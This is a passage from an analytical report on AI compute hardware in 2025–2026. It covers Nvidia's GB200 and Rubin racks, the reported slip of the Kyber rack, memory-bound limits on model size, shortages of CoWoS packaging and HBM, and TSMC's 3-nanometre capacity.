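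An operator may also keep one tray of four GPUs as a spare. It then pays for 72 GPUs but trains on 68, so the speed ratio drops to 2.5 × 68 ÷ 72, or 2.36, and the break-even point rises to 68%.

The spare is usually worth having. Suppose each tray works 99% of the time. A job that needs all 18 trays could run only 83% of the time, while a job that needs any 17 of them could run almost 99% of the time. Keeping a spare therefore raises availability by about 15 percentage points and break-even by four. A spare tray doesn't help if a backplane fault cuts off several trays together.

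The 2.5 is a peak figure, and new chips rarely get as close to their peak as old ones. Patel and Nishball's own benchmarks show how much the H100 gained from better software. On 16-bit GPT-3 training, its utilisation rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, on the same hardware. The GB200 had to compete with an H100 that had been through all that tuning. The break-even point is sensitive to this:

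| Actual speed per GPU, relative to an H100 | Break-even with all 72 GPUs | Break-even with one spare tray |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 64% | 68% |
| 2.0 times | 80% | 85% |
| 1.75 times | 91% | 97% |

The last row applies if the GB200 reaches only 70% of the H100's utilisation. At that level, a rack with a spare tray could tolerate less than one day of downtime a month. Weak software would have used up most of the margin above the 64% threshold before any cable failed.

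Besides cost, the decision depends on how many GPUs a single fault can disable. When an H100 server breaks, a training run loses eight GPUs and the operator can switch in another server. A bad backplane in a GB200 rack can disable 72. A laboratory with working H100 clusters therefore had good reason to wait until other buyers had found the faults.

### How the racks became usable

The start of frontier training on GB200 racks is hard to date, but if Patel and Nishball were right, it came after 20 August 2025. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis was writing about the backplane faults in the past tense. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) recall many reliability problems while production was rising and say Nvidia did a lot of work to fix them.

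It is less clear what that work involved. In 2025, Patel and Nishball had asked Nvidia for better diagnostic tools and stricter tests at the manufacturers that assemble the racks, and had expected the software to improve with use. The work was probably a mixture of these, because nothing in either account suggests a single bad part that Nvidia could replace.

The evidence that the next generation benefited is better. Vera Rubin uses the same Oberon layout, but its compute trays no longer need internal cables. CoreWeave tested a pre-production Rubin rack with a model whose experts were spread across many GPUs, which relies heavily on the backplane, and Ibarra and colleagues took the results as proof that the backplane was working well. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said in November 2026 that its largest cloud customers had brought Rubin racks into production in about a month, twice as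 fast as with the GB200's generation, which implies about two months for the earlier racks. "Production" must include ordinary work such as answering users, since the largest training runs took longer.

Between 1 and 11 September 2026, Nvidia lowered the listed link speed of each Rubin GPU from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second without explanation, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Hardwareluxx reports that this was mainly because Nvidia could not get clean signals at 56 gigahertz and went down to 47, which is easier on the connectors and cables. That 16% cut in frequency is close to the 17% cut in link speed, which is consistent with the explanation. Rubin's links are still much faster than Blackwell's, but copper had less room for higher speeds than Nvidia had planned for.

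### Kyber's circuit-board midplane

Kyber is meant to double the scale-up domain to 144 GPUs. Cable cartridges for that many would be very bulky, so Nvidia replaced them with a midplane, a large printed circuit board in the middle of the rack. Compute blades plug into one side and switch blades into the other.

In the version Nvidia showed in March 2026, Patel and colleagues counted 36 compute blades with four GPUs each, in two groups of 18, each with its own midplane. Twelve switch blades carry six switch chips each, 72 in all. Each GPU has 72 links and each switch chip has 144, which works out to one link between every GPU and every switch chip, or 10,368 in total, so data can pass between any two GPUs through a single switch chip. Patel and colleagues stressed that they were describing prototypes and that Nvidia would redo the design for Rubin Ultra.

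Even with the board, short copper cables connect the switches to the midplane, because the distance is too great for wiring printed on a board.

Manufacturers build such a board by pressing together many thin layers of wiring and connecting them through tiny plated holes. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kyber board has 156 layers, while a modern high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20. A defect in an inner layer can't be reached for repair and can make the whole board useless. As a hypothetical example, if each layer had a 99.5% chance of being made correctly, 90% of 20-layer boards would work but only 46% of 156-layer boards would.

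### The reported slip to 2028

On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, into 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes it as saying that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". Nvidia's fallback had been to join two 72-GPU racks back to back, but it dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden". SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to build a larger domain for Rubin Ultra.

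Switches with built-in optics, which could join many racks into one domain, would not arrive until Feynman, the generation after Rubin, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. In March, Patel and colleagues had expected an optical system of 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs across eight racks, but only in small test volumes.

Among the suppliers, shares in Ibiden, a Japanese maker of circuit boards, fell by as much as 10%, and shares in Kingboard Laminates fell 18% in Hong Kong, The Decoder reports. Analysts it quoted attributed much of the fall to profit-taking after very large gains. Nvidia's shares rose about 1.4% on the Monday, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*.

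Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact, but the trade newspaper Digitimes treated this as a denial of the delay. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, wrote that Nvidia rejected the reports of a slip to 2028 and said its plans were unchanged. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that supply-chain sources in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to affect Nvidia's chip plans or the wider server business. Jensen Huang's denial in Tokyo later that month did not cover Kyber.

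Nvidia has since neither publicly accepted the 2028 date for Kyber nor shown that the rack will arrive sooner. When Colette Kress gave an assurance about Nvidia's roadmap in November, she did not mention Kyber. On 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, but this is a different product. It is a smaller 72-GPU Rubin rack for use in orbit, due to launch in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026). A delay to Kyber seems more likely than not, because the SemiAnalysis report is detailed and the replies to it have been vague.

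One Nvidia customer appears to be trying an easier version of this design. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is designing a rack called Kessel with 72 Rubin GPUs around an 84-layer midplane, Tom's Hardware reports, citing SemiAnalysis. The board has just over half as many layers as Kyber's, but it needs a more expensive material and would still be exceptionally hard to make. Kyber's difficulty may come more from its size than from its use of a midplane.

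If Kyber is late, buyers would still get the same number of GPU packages, but in domains half the size. Patel and colleagues had listed Rubin Ultra for the existing 72-GPU rack as well as for Kyber, and Nvidia reportedly plans to make up the shortfall in Kyber racks by selling more of the existing ones. Buyers could also choose AMD's competing Helios rack, which offers 31 terabytes of memory and 260 terabytes per second of link capacity, against 20.7 and 216 for Vera Rubin, according to Hardwareluxx.

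### How rack memory limits model size

The size of the domain affects which models a company can offer to users at a reasonable speed. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes forecasts of AI scaling, estimated the limit on model size in 2026 from the memory in each rack. His estimates were about 27 trillion parameters for GB200 racks, 83 trillion for Rubin and 442 trillion for Kyber. For eight-GPU H100 servers, the same method gives only 1.3 trillion.

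To produce a token, the GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory. If the model is too big for one rack, the request passes through several in turn, and each rack adds delay. Nesov set a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. The estimate assumes a common technique in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, yielding three tokens per pass. Each pass can therefore take up to 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds.

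A GB200 memory stack holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1 terabyte per second. All the stacks work in parallel, so the rack can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds. Nesov gives half the memory to the parameters and half to the notes that the model keeps on each user's conversation. Reading the parameters takes 12 milliseconds per rack. Reading the notes takes 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are, because a request waits only for its own group's share at each one. For N racks:

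time per pass = 12 × N + 12 milliseconds

Two racks take 36 milliseconds, just inside the target, and three take 48, so the maximum is two. Each rack has 72 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 13.8 terabytes in total, so two racks have 27.6 terabytes. Half of that, 13.8 terabytes, is available for parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, it holds 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

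The Kyber figure assumes the original four-die Rubin Ultra. The last two rows of the table apply Nesov's method to the two-die version, which has half the memory per package:

| System | Memory per rack | Racks in sequence | Largest model, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 72 packages | 13.8 TB | 2 | 27.6 trillion |
| Rubin, 72 packages | 20.7 TB | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Kyber, 144 four-die packages | 110.6 TB | 4 | 442 trillion |
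| Kyber, 144 two-die packages | 55.3 TB | 4 | 221 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra in the existing rack, 72 two-die packages | 27.6 TB | 4 | 111 trillion |

If both SemiAnalysis reports are right, Nvidia's best rack of 2027 will support models about a quarter as large as originally planned. Those models would still be a third larger than Rubin can support and four times as large as the GB200 can.

The limits change in jumps because the number of racks must be a whole number. GB300 racks have 50% more memory than GB200 racks but need 36 milliseconds to read it, so only one fits within the target and the limit drops to about 20 trillion. Rubin's limit nearly dropped in the same way. TechRadar reports that Nvidia cut the listed memory speed of each GPU from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, along with its link speed. Reading the 288 gigabytes now takes 15 milliseconds instead of 13. Four racks then need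 exactly 37.5 milliseconds, which leaves no time to spare but keeps the limit at 83 trillion.

These are all upper limits. Nesov left out network and arithmetic delays, and storing parameters in 8 bits would halve every number. However, the method does not rely on guesses about training compute, which Anthropic said in December 2026 are typically too high.

The models whose size is public are far below the limit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Ibarra and colleagues calculate that it takes up about 1.5 terabytes in a 4-bit format. That is about a ninth of the memory in a single GB200 rack. Developers such as Anthropic and Google do not publish their models' sizes, so they may have larger models that are closer to the limit. Even so, Kyber's absence is unlikely to hold back many products in 2027.

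The limit applies to serving a model, not to training it. During training no user is waiting for the next token, so a developer can spread a model over as many racks as it likes. However, developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and slow generation lengthens that stage. Even so, a developer could train a model too large for its racks to serve quickly, then offer it at a lower speed or use it to teach a smaller one.

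## Shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory

The amount of memory in a rack depends on Nvidia's supply as well as its designs. CoWoS packaging limited the output of AI accelerators from 2023 until early 2025, and since then HBM has been the scarcer input. Logic wafers were much easier to get than either, at least until 2026.

### The packaging shortage of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Nvidia's H100 was sold out until the following year. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis, found that TSMC could make enough logic dies. Sales of phones and PCs were weak, and TSMC was using less than 70% of its N5 capacity. Nvidia ordered more wafers than it could use immediately and had TSMC store them, almost finished, until the packaging lines had room.

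CoWoS had no such slack because most of its capacity already went to AI. TSMC could reuse some equipment from an older packaging process for phone chips, but only for certain steps. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said a customer had phoned within the previous two days asking for a big increase in packaging capacity, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request.

HBM was also scarce in 2023, but supply was growing. SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for HBM3, the generation that most H100s used. Samsung expected to start shipping HBM3 later that year, and Micron was a generation behind.

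By analysts' estimates, TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A government that had planned in 2023 to limit AI through the packaging shortage would have had to stop TSMC from expanding, because the shortage did not last on its own.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and memory makers rarely give separate sales figures for HBM. The most detailed public account of the shift from a packaging shortage to a memory shortage is therefore a set of quarterly estimates by Epoch AI, covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

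Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the number of chips each company sold, which Epoch AI infers from revenue and likely prices. It adds chips that used up components but didn't appear in sales, such as unsold stock and chips that export controls left stranded. It then works out how much of each component those chips needed. For packaging the formula is:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

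Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells a million accelerators in one quarter, that 16 packages fit on a wafer, and that 95% of packages work. The company would have used about 65,800 wafers. Because of the eight-week packaging lag, Epoch AI would assign two thirds of them to the previous quarter and one third to the quarter of the sale.

The last step is to divide by total supply. Epoch AI estimates total CoWoS supply by interpolating linearly between analysts' year-end figures. It estimates total HBM supply by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, so HBM is measured in dollars rather than gigabytes. The four American designers buy the newest and most expensive memory, so their share of the gigabytes was probably somewhat lower than their share of the dollars.

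Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. It picks a value from every range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then publishes the median result and the range that holds 90% of the results. This method shows how much the known uncertainties affect the shares, but it cannot correct an input range that was wrong to begin with.

Epoch AI used Nvidia's accounts to check its estimate of what an H20 chip costs to make. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in 2025 after the United States restricted their sale to China. Epoch AI divided that sum by its cost estimate and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that outside reports had given. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025, 69%, is also close to the 68% published by TrendForce, a market research firm. Other checks are less independent. Epoch AI compares its CoWoS shares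 with those of SemiWiki, an industry website, but it also uses SemiWiki's capacity figures to calculate them.

The estimates leave out some buyers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, and they probably understate Google's and Amazon's use because those companies' inventories don't appear in their accounts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* recommends trusting the annual totals over the figures for any single quarter.

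### From packaging to memory

The combined share of the four designers shows when each component was tight:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

A high share does not prove that a component was the binding constraint, and the remainder is not necessarily spare, because it includes other companies' purchases and errors in the estimates. But the two columns move in opposite directions, and the timing fits suppliers' statements. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out of HBM for 2025, while stocks of the older CoWoS-S packaging were building up by the middle of that year. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained scarce for longer.

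The supply of HBM tightened as Nvidia moved to chips with much more memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. Chinese companies had stockpiled memory before an American ban on HBM sales to China, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung sent them 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. Their exit from the market after the ban freed supply for American designers, who used it up within the year.

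For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Its methodology page gives 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The CoWoS figures differ mainly because they measure supply over different periods. The methodology page uses capacity in the calendar year, about 644,000 wafers. The higher estimate uses a period about eight weeks earlier, to match when TSMC packaged the chips sold in 2025. Because TSMC was adding capacity every month, the earlier period had less, between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers.

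If the designers used 87% of 644,000 wafers, they used about 560,000, which is 93% of the midpoint of the smaller range. The match is only approximate because the two pages also treat unsold stock differently. By either estimate, the designers took most of the packaging and a small part of the logic.

Their spending on components more than doubled in a year, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase:

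| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of component costs by the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. If the errors in the cost estimates all pushed the share in the same direction, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%.

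A component can limit output even if it accounts for a small share of costs. In 2024 packaging was less than a fifth of component spending, yet the shortage of it limited output. It also matters to governments who makes the scarce component. One company in Taiwan controlled the packaging that was scarce in 2024. A year later the scarce component was high-bandwidth memory, made by two companies in South Korea and one in the United States. A government may have influence over one of these inputs, but a different one may be scarce by the time its rules take effect.

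### Why HBM supply grows slowly

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as the memory in a PC, but manufacturers stack eight, 12 or more dies on top of a base die and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Patel and colleagues explain that each stack in the H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. The vertical wires take up space on every die, and some stacks fail during assembly. By a common industry estimate, a gigabyte of HBM needs three to four times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a plant that switches to HBM produces less memory in total.

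Like larger packages, taller stacks waste more, because one bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. At a 99% success rate per layer, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks.

Yield does not seem to be the main obstacle at SK Hynix now. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company's yields of HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, had beaten its plan by October 2026. Its newest plant, M15X in Cheongju, would reach full capacity by the end of the year. After that, SK Hynix needs new buildings. It is putting up the shells of the next plants early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, to avoid excess capacity if orders fall.

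HBM also competes with ordinary memory for wafers. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for July to September and named memory for ordinary servers, alongside HBM4, as a driver of its results. With company-wide margins that high, a customer who wants more HBM has to offer a lot to make it worthwhile to switch wafers from ordinary memory. SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and plants take a long time to build. The company benefits when customers believe this forecast, but it is also spending money on the same assumption.

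Each new generation of HBM also starts at low volumes. HBM4, which Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use, was scarce in early 2026, and SK Hynix began shipping it in volume only in the third quarter, about when Rubin's first production shipments began. Nvidia had planned to launch Rubin in the second half of the year anyway, so it is hard to show that the memory shortage delayed it. The shortage more likely limited how many GPUs Nvidia could ship.

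The memory shortage also seems to have changed specifications. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more HBM4 with eight layers instead of 12. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董) links the lower memory speed that Nvidia listed in September to the same supply problem. This is plausible because more stacks pass the final test when the required speed is lower.

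### How much CoWoS capacity TSMC is adding

Packaging stayed scarce when memory became scarce too. In July 2026, C.C. Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Estimates of how fast TSMC is expanding vary a good deal, and TSMC has confirmed none of them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry figures cited by TrendForce. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) both repeat figures from the Taiwanese press, so they probably count as one source.

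| Date | Estimated CoWoS wafers a month | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | TecnoAndroid, AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2027 | 227,000 (a target) | Tom's Hardware |
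| End of 2028 | 260,000 | TecnoAndroid, AsiaAI.FYI |

The later rows don't form a single forecast, probably because some of the estimates are out of date or count different things. Taken together, they would have TSMC going from 227,000 wafers in 2027 to 260,000 a year later. That is growth of about 15%, a sharp slowdown for a company that had just doubled its capacity. The estimates agree that capacity will at least double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

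The number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans packages 9.5 times the limit for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. By area alone, a wafer has room for about 15 packages of the current size but fewer than nine of the larger size. If every customer moved to the larger size, doubling the number of wafers would produce only about 16% more packages, although each would hold more silicon.

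Equipment is another limit. Chen reported in July that toolmakers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver. By then, according to TSMC executive Cliff Hou, the company's forecast of the equipment it needed had grown to 1.9 times the original estimate. TSMC reportedly stopped haggling over prices for that year's orders so that the machines would arrive on time.

Newer chips also take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long on a test machine as Hopper did, and Rubin may need up to seven times as long, so each machine can test fewer chips. A shortage of test machines could limit the supply of finished chips even if TSMC's packaging lines kept up.

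### Alternatives to TSMC's packaging

Some of the demand that TSMC can't meet goes to outside packagers, and TecnoAndroid reports that Amkor, ASE and UMC have all seen more of it. Nvidia is paying to expand this group. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and billions more for SPIL, another packager. The substrate maker Kinsus is to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level.

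TSMC is also outsourcing some of the packaging work. In October it signed a five-year, $2 billion contract for GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, to make silicon interposers. Production won't increase until the first half of 2028, and interposers are only one part of the package.

Intel offers the most complete alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Its EMIB-T process replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under the dies. TecnoAndroid considers it especially suited to the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design. Taiwanese analysts estimate that its capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be 7 to 10% of TSMC's estimated capacity in 2027 and about 16% in 2028.

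Intel has yet to show that it can deliver at that scale. Lip-Bu Tan, its chief executive, said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its targets for yield and reliability and that Intel was preparing for customers' 2027 products. In October an analyst asked C.C. Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then couldn't get enough supply. Wei hinted strongly that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. His answer suggests that TSMC expects to have some spare capacity by then, or at least would rather find capacity for those customers than lose them.

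These alternatives weaken TSMC's hold on packaging only slowly. If the estimates are right, TSMC will still do most of the world's advanced packaging for AI in 2028, but a rule aimed only at TSMC would by then not cover an Intel line with more capacity than all of TSMC's CoWoS lines had at the end of 2024.

### Buying years ahead

HBM has no comparable alternative, so buyers have tried to secure it with money and long contracts. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory deals. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines from ASML.

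By October SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from ten a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. The agreements typically last five years, set a price range and require a deposit. SK Hynix said its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, but this includes deals still under negotiation. The signed agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

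These contracts also determine who will be able to build AI systems. A company that wants to start making accelerators in 2028 will find much of the memory already promised to others, however much it is willing to pay. A few suppliers and their biggest customers are privately making the kind of allocation decisions that Sastry and colleagues had in mind for governments.

### Which input was scarcest in late 2026

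Epoch AI's component data ends in 2025, so evidence about shortages in late 2026 has to come from what companies say and do. Kim Ki-tae, SK Hynix's head of HBM sales, said in October that customers were asking for more than twice the volume the company could supply, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*. Buyers often ask for more than they need in a shortage, so the true gap is probably smaller.

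Nvidia's design choices are better evidence. A Rubin GPU with eight 12-layer stacks has 96 layers of memory and 288 gigabytes. With eight 8-layer stacks, it has 64 layers and 192 gigabytes. The memory dies needed for 100,000 GPUs of the first version would be enough for 150,000 of the second, but those GPUs would need 50% more packages and logic dies. A designer would accept that only if memory were harder to get than packaging and logic, or so expensive that it made sense to economise. In October, SK Hynix likewise described shorter stacks as a way for customers to build more accelerators from a limited supply.

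Nvidia may make a similar change to Rubin Ultra. In August it was testing at least three versions, some with less memory than planned, partly because it might not be able to get enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Reportedly Weighs Lower-Memory Rubin Ultra GPU Designs To Ease HBM Bottleneck*, which relays a report by The Information. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving from 12 layers per stack to eight. At 4 gigabytes per layer, a two-die Rubin Ultra would then have 256 gigabytes instead of 384, less than the standard Rubin with 12-layer stacks. It would keep all eight stacks, so its memory would be little or no slower. Developers would need 50% more GPUs to hold the same model.

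Heat and packaging yields are also reasons to use shorter stacks, as the August report on Rubin noted, so scarcity may not be the only reason for the change. Even so, HBM was most likely the binding constraint for Nvidia in late 2026, followed closely by packaging. The order may have been different for other designers. Those turning to Intel, for instance, may have found packaging harder to get than memory.

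Shorter stacks ease the memory shortage but increase demand for packaging and processor wafers, because every extra Rubin GPU needs space on a CoWoS line and two large dies from TSMC's 3-nanometre node. AI companies were by then competing with phone makers for wafers at that node.

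## TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity

Through 2025, advanced logic was only a soft constraint on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers that year, so they could have doubled their use by outbidding phone and PC makers for a seventh of the rest. They could afford to because wafers account for little of a GPU's price. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre node (N3) costs about $20,000. If it yields enough good dies for 20 large GPUs, the logic in each costs $1,000, while a cloud company pays about $54,000 per GPU for a GB200 rack. Doubling the wafer price would add about 2% to the price per GPU.

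AI chip companies can secure more wafers by outbidding other customers only while those customers hold most of the supply. In 2026, AI chips came to use more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) capacity, leaving much less for AI companies to buy from then on.

### How AI came to fill one node

N3 chips went on sale in 2023, mostly in phones and PCs, and the main customers were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, describes how the main accelerator families then moved to N3 at around the same time. Nvidia moved from a variant of N5 for Blackwell to N3 for Rubin. Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025, and v8 also uses it. Amazon's Trainium3 followed in early 2026. AMD had adopted N3 earlier with the MI350, and its next chip, the MI400, uses the newer 2-nanometre node (N2) for its compute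 dies but keeps N3 for other parts.

Other chips used alongside the accelerators also take up N3 capacity. These include Nvidia's Vera processor, the switch chips in Nvidia's racks, and the signal processors in the newest optical transceivers. Memory uses some of the capacity too, because N3 customers include makers of the base dies under HBM stacks, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

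Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting host processors and networking as well as accelerators. If AI companies bought all the remaining N3 wafers, their supply would grow by 67% at a 60% share but only 16% at an 86% share. The 2027 figure comes from a model, and part of the rise reflects phone makers' own plans to move to N2, so AI will not have displaced all of them.

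### How many wafers phones could give up

Phones were the obvious place to look for more. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated what AI companies could make from some of them:

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 25% | 109,000 | 700,000 | 1.5 million |

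The Rubin figures look low. A wafer has room for about 60 maximum-size dies, and each Rubin GPU needs two. At typical yields of 50 to 85%, one wafer should supply 15 to 25 GPUs, but the second row of the table implies only six or seven. Chiam and colleagues may have included the N3 processors and switch chips that go into the rack with each GPU, which would explain part of the gap.

Shifting phone wafers to AI chips could not have ended the shortage, whatever the right number is. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, reported in June that N3 output had reached as much as 175,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a quarter of the phone wafers is about 5% of a year's output. AI already had nearly 60%, so its supply would grow by about 9%, and the extra dies would still need memory and packaging.

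### The shortage after March 2026

Chiam and colleagues expected expensive memory to depress phone sales and free some wafers. TSMC saw less weakness in phone sales than they did. C.C. Wei said in April that the phone and PC markets had softened a little but that high-end phones, whose chips TSMC makes, were still doing well. TSMC's phone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter to the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, although new phone models usually come out around then and some of their chips use N2.

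Based on the revenue shares TSMC reports, its revenue from high-performance computing, which is mostly AI but includes other processors, rose from about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Phone revenue fell from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period. AI revenue therefore grew mainly because of new output and higher prices, and only a little at the expense of phones.

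N3 became TSMC's largest node by revenue over the same months. It made up 25% of revenue in the first quarter, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026). In the third quarter it made up 33%, compared with 28% for N5, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*.

None of this closed the gap between supply and demand. In July, an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked whether demand for N3 and newer nodes exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that all three were still in short supply. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* (2026) reports that Wei joked to customers at a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", and that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive,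 came on stage a few minutes later and asked for more.

It is less clear whether wafers were ever the binding constraint. In January, cloud companies told Wei that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon rather than electricity. In March, Chiam and colleagues agreed, and thought packaging was easing. By July, however, Wei said packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth. Nvidia then moved towards shorter memory stacks, which need more logic dies for the same total memory. It is unlikely to have done so if N3 had been its scarcest input. A designer with a smaller share of TSMC's wafers could easily have run out of logic dies first.

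### Why TSMC did not build sooner

The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. The company has raised it quickly since then:

| Period | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026, budget set in January | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, budget since July | $60–64 billion |
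| January–September 2026, actual | $40.6 billion |

TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter of 2026, 40% more than in the third, to reach even the bottom of its current budget. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason for the higher budget in July and rising equipment prices as the second, so not all of the increase buys extra capacity.

The slow start was partly deliberate. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked about fears of an AI bubble. Wei answered that he was "also very nervous about it", since careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies about their returns from AI and checking their finances. In July he said that each customer's forecast is honest but the combined total is not true. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate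 and checks the progress of customers' data centres and racks so that its chips don't end up in storage.

Overestimating demand is riskier for TSMC than for a chip designer, because the designer can order fewer wafers the next year while TSMC is left with an empty factory. The company has kept capital spending at around 30% of revenue for three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), and in April its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he expected revenue to keep growing faster than investment.

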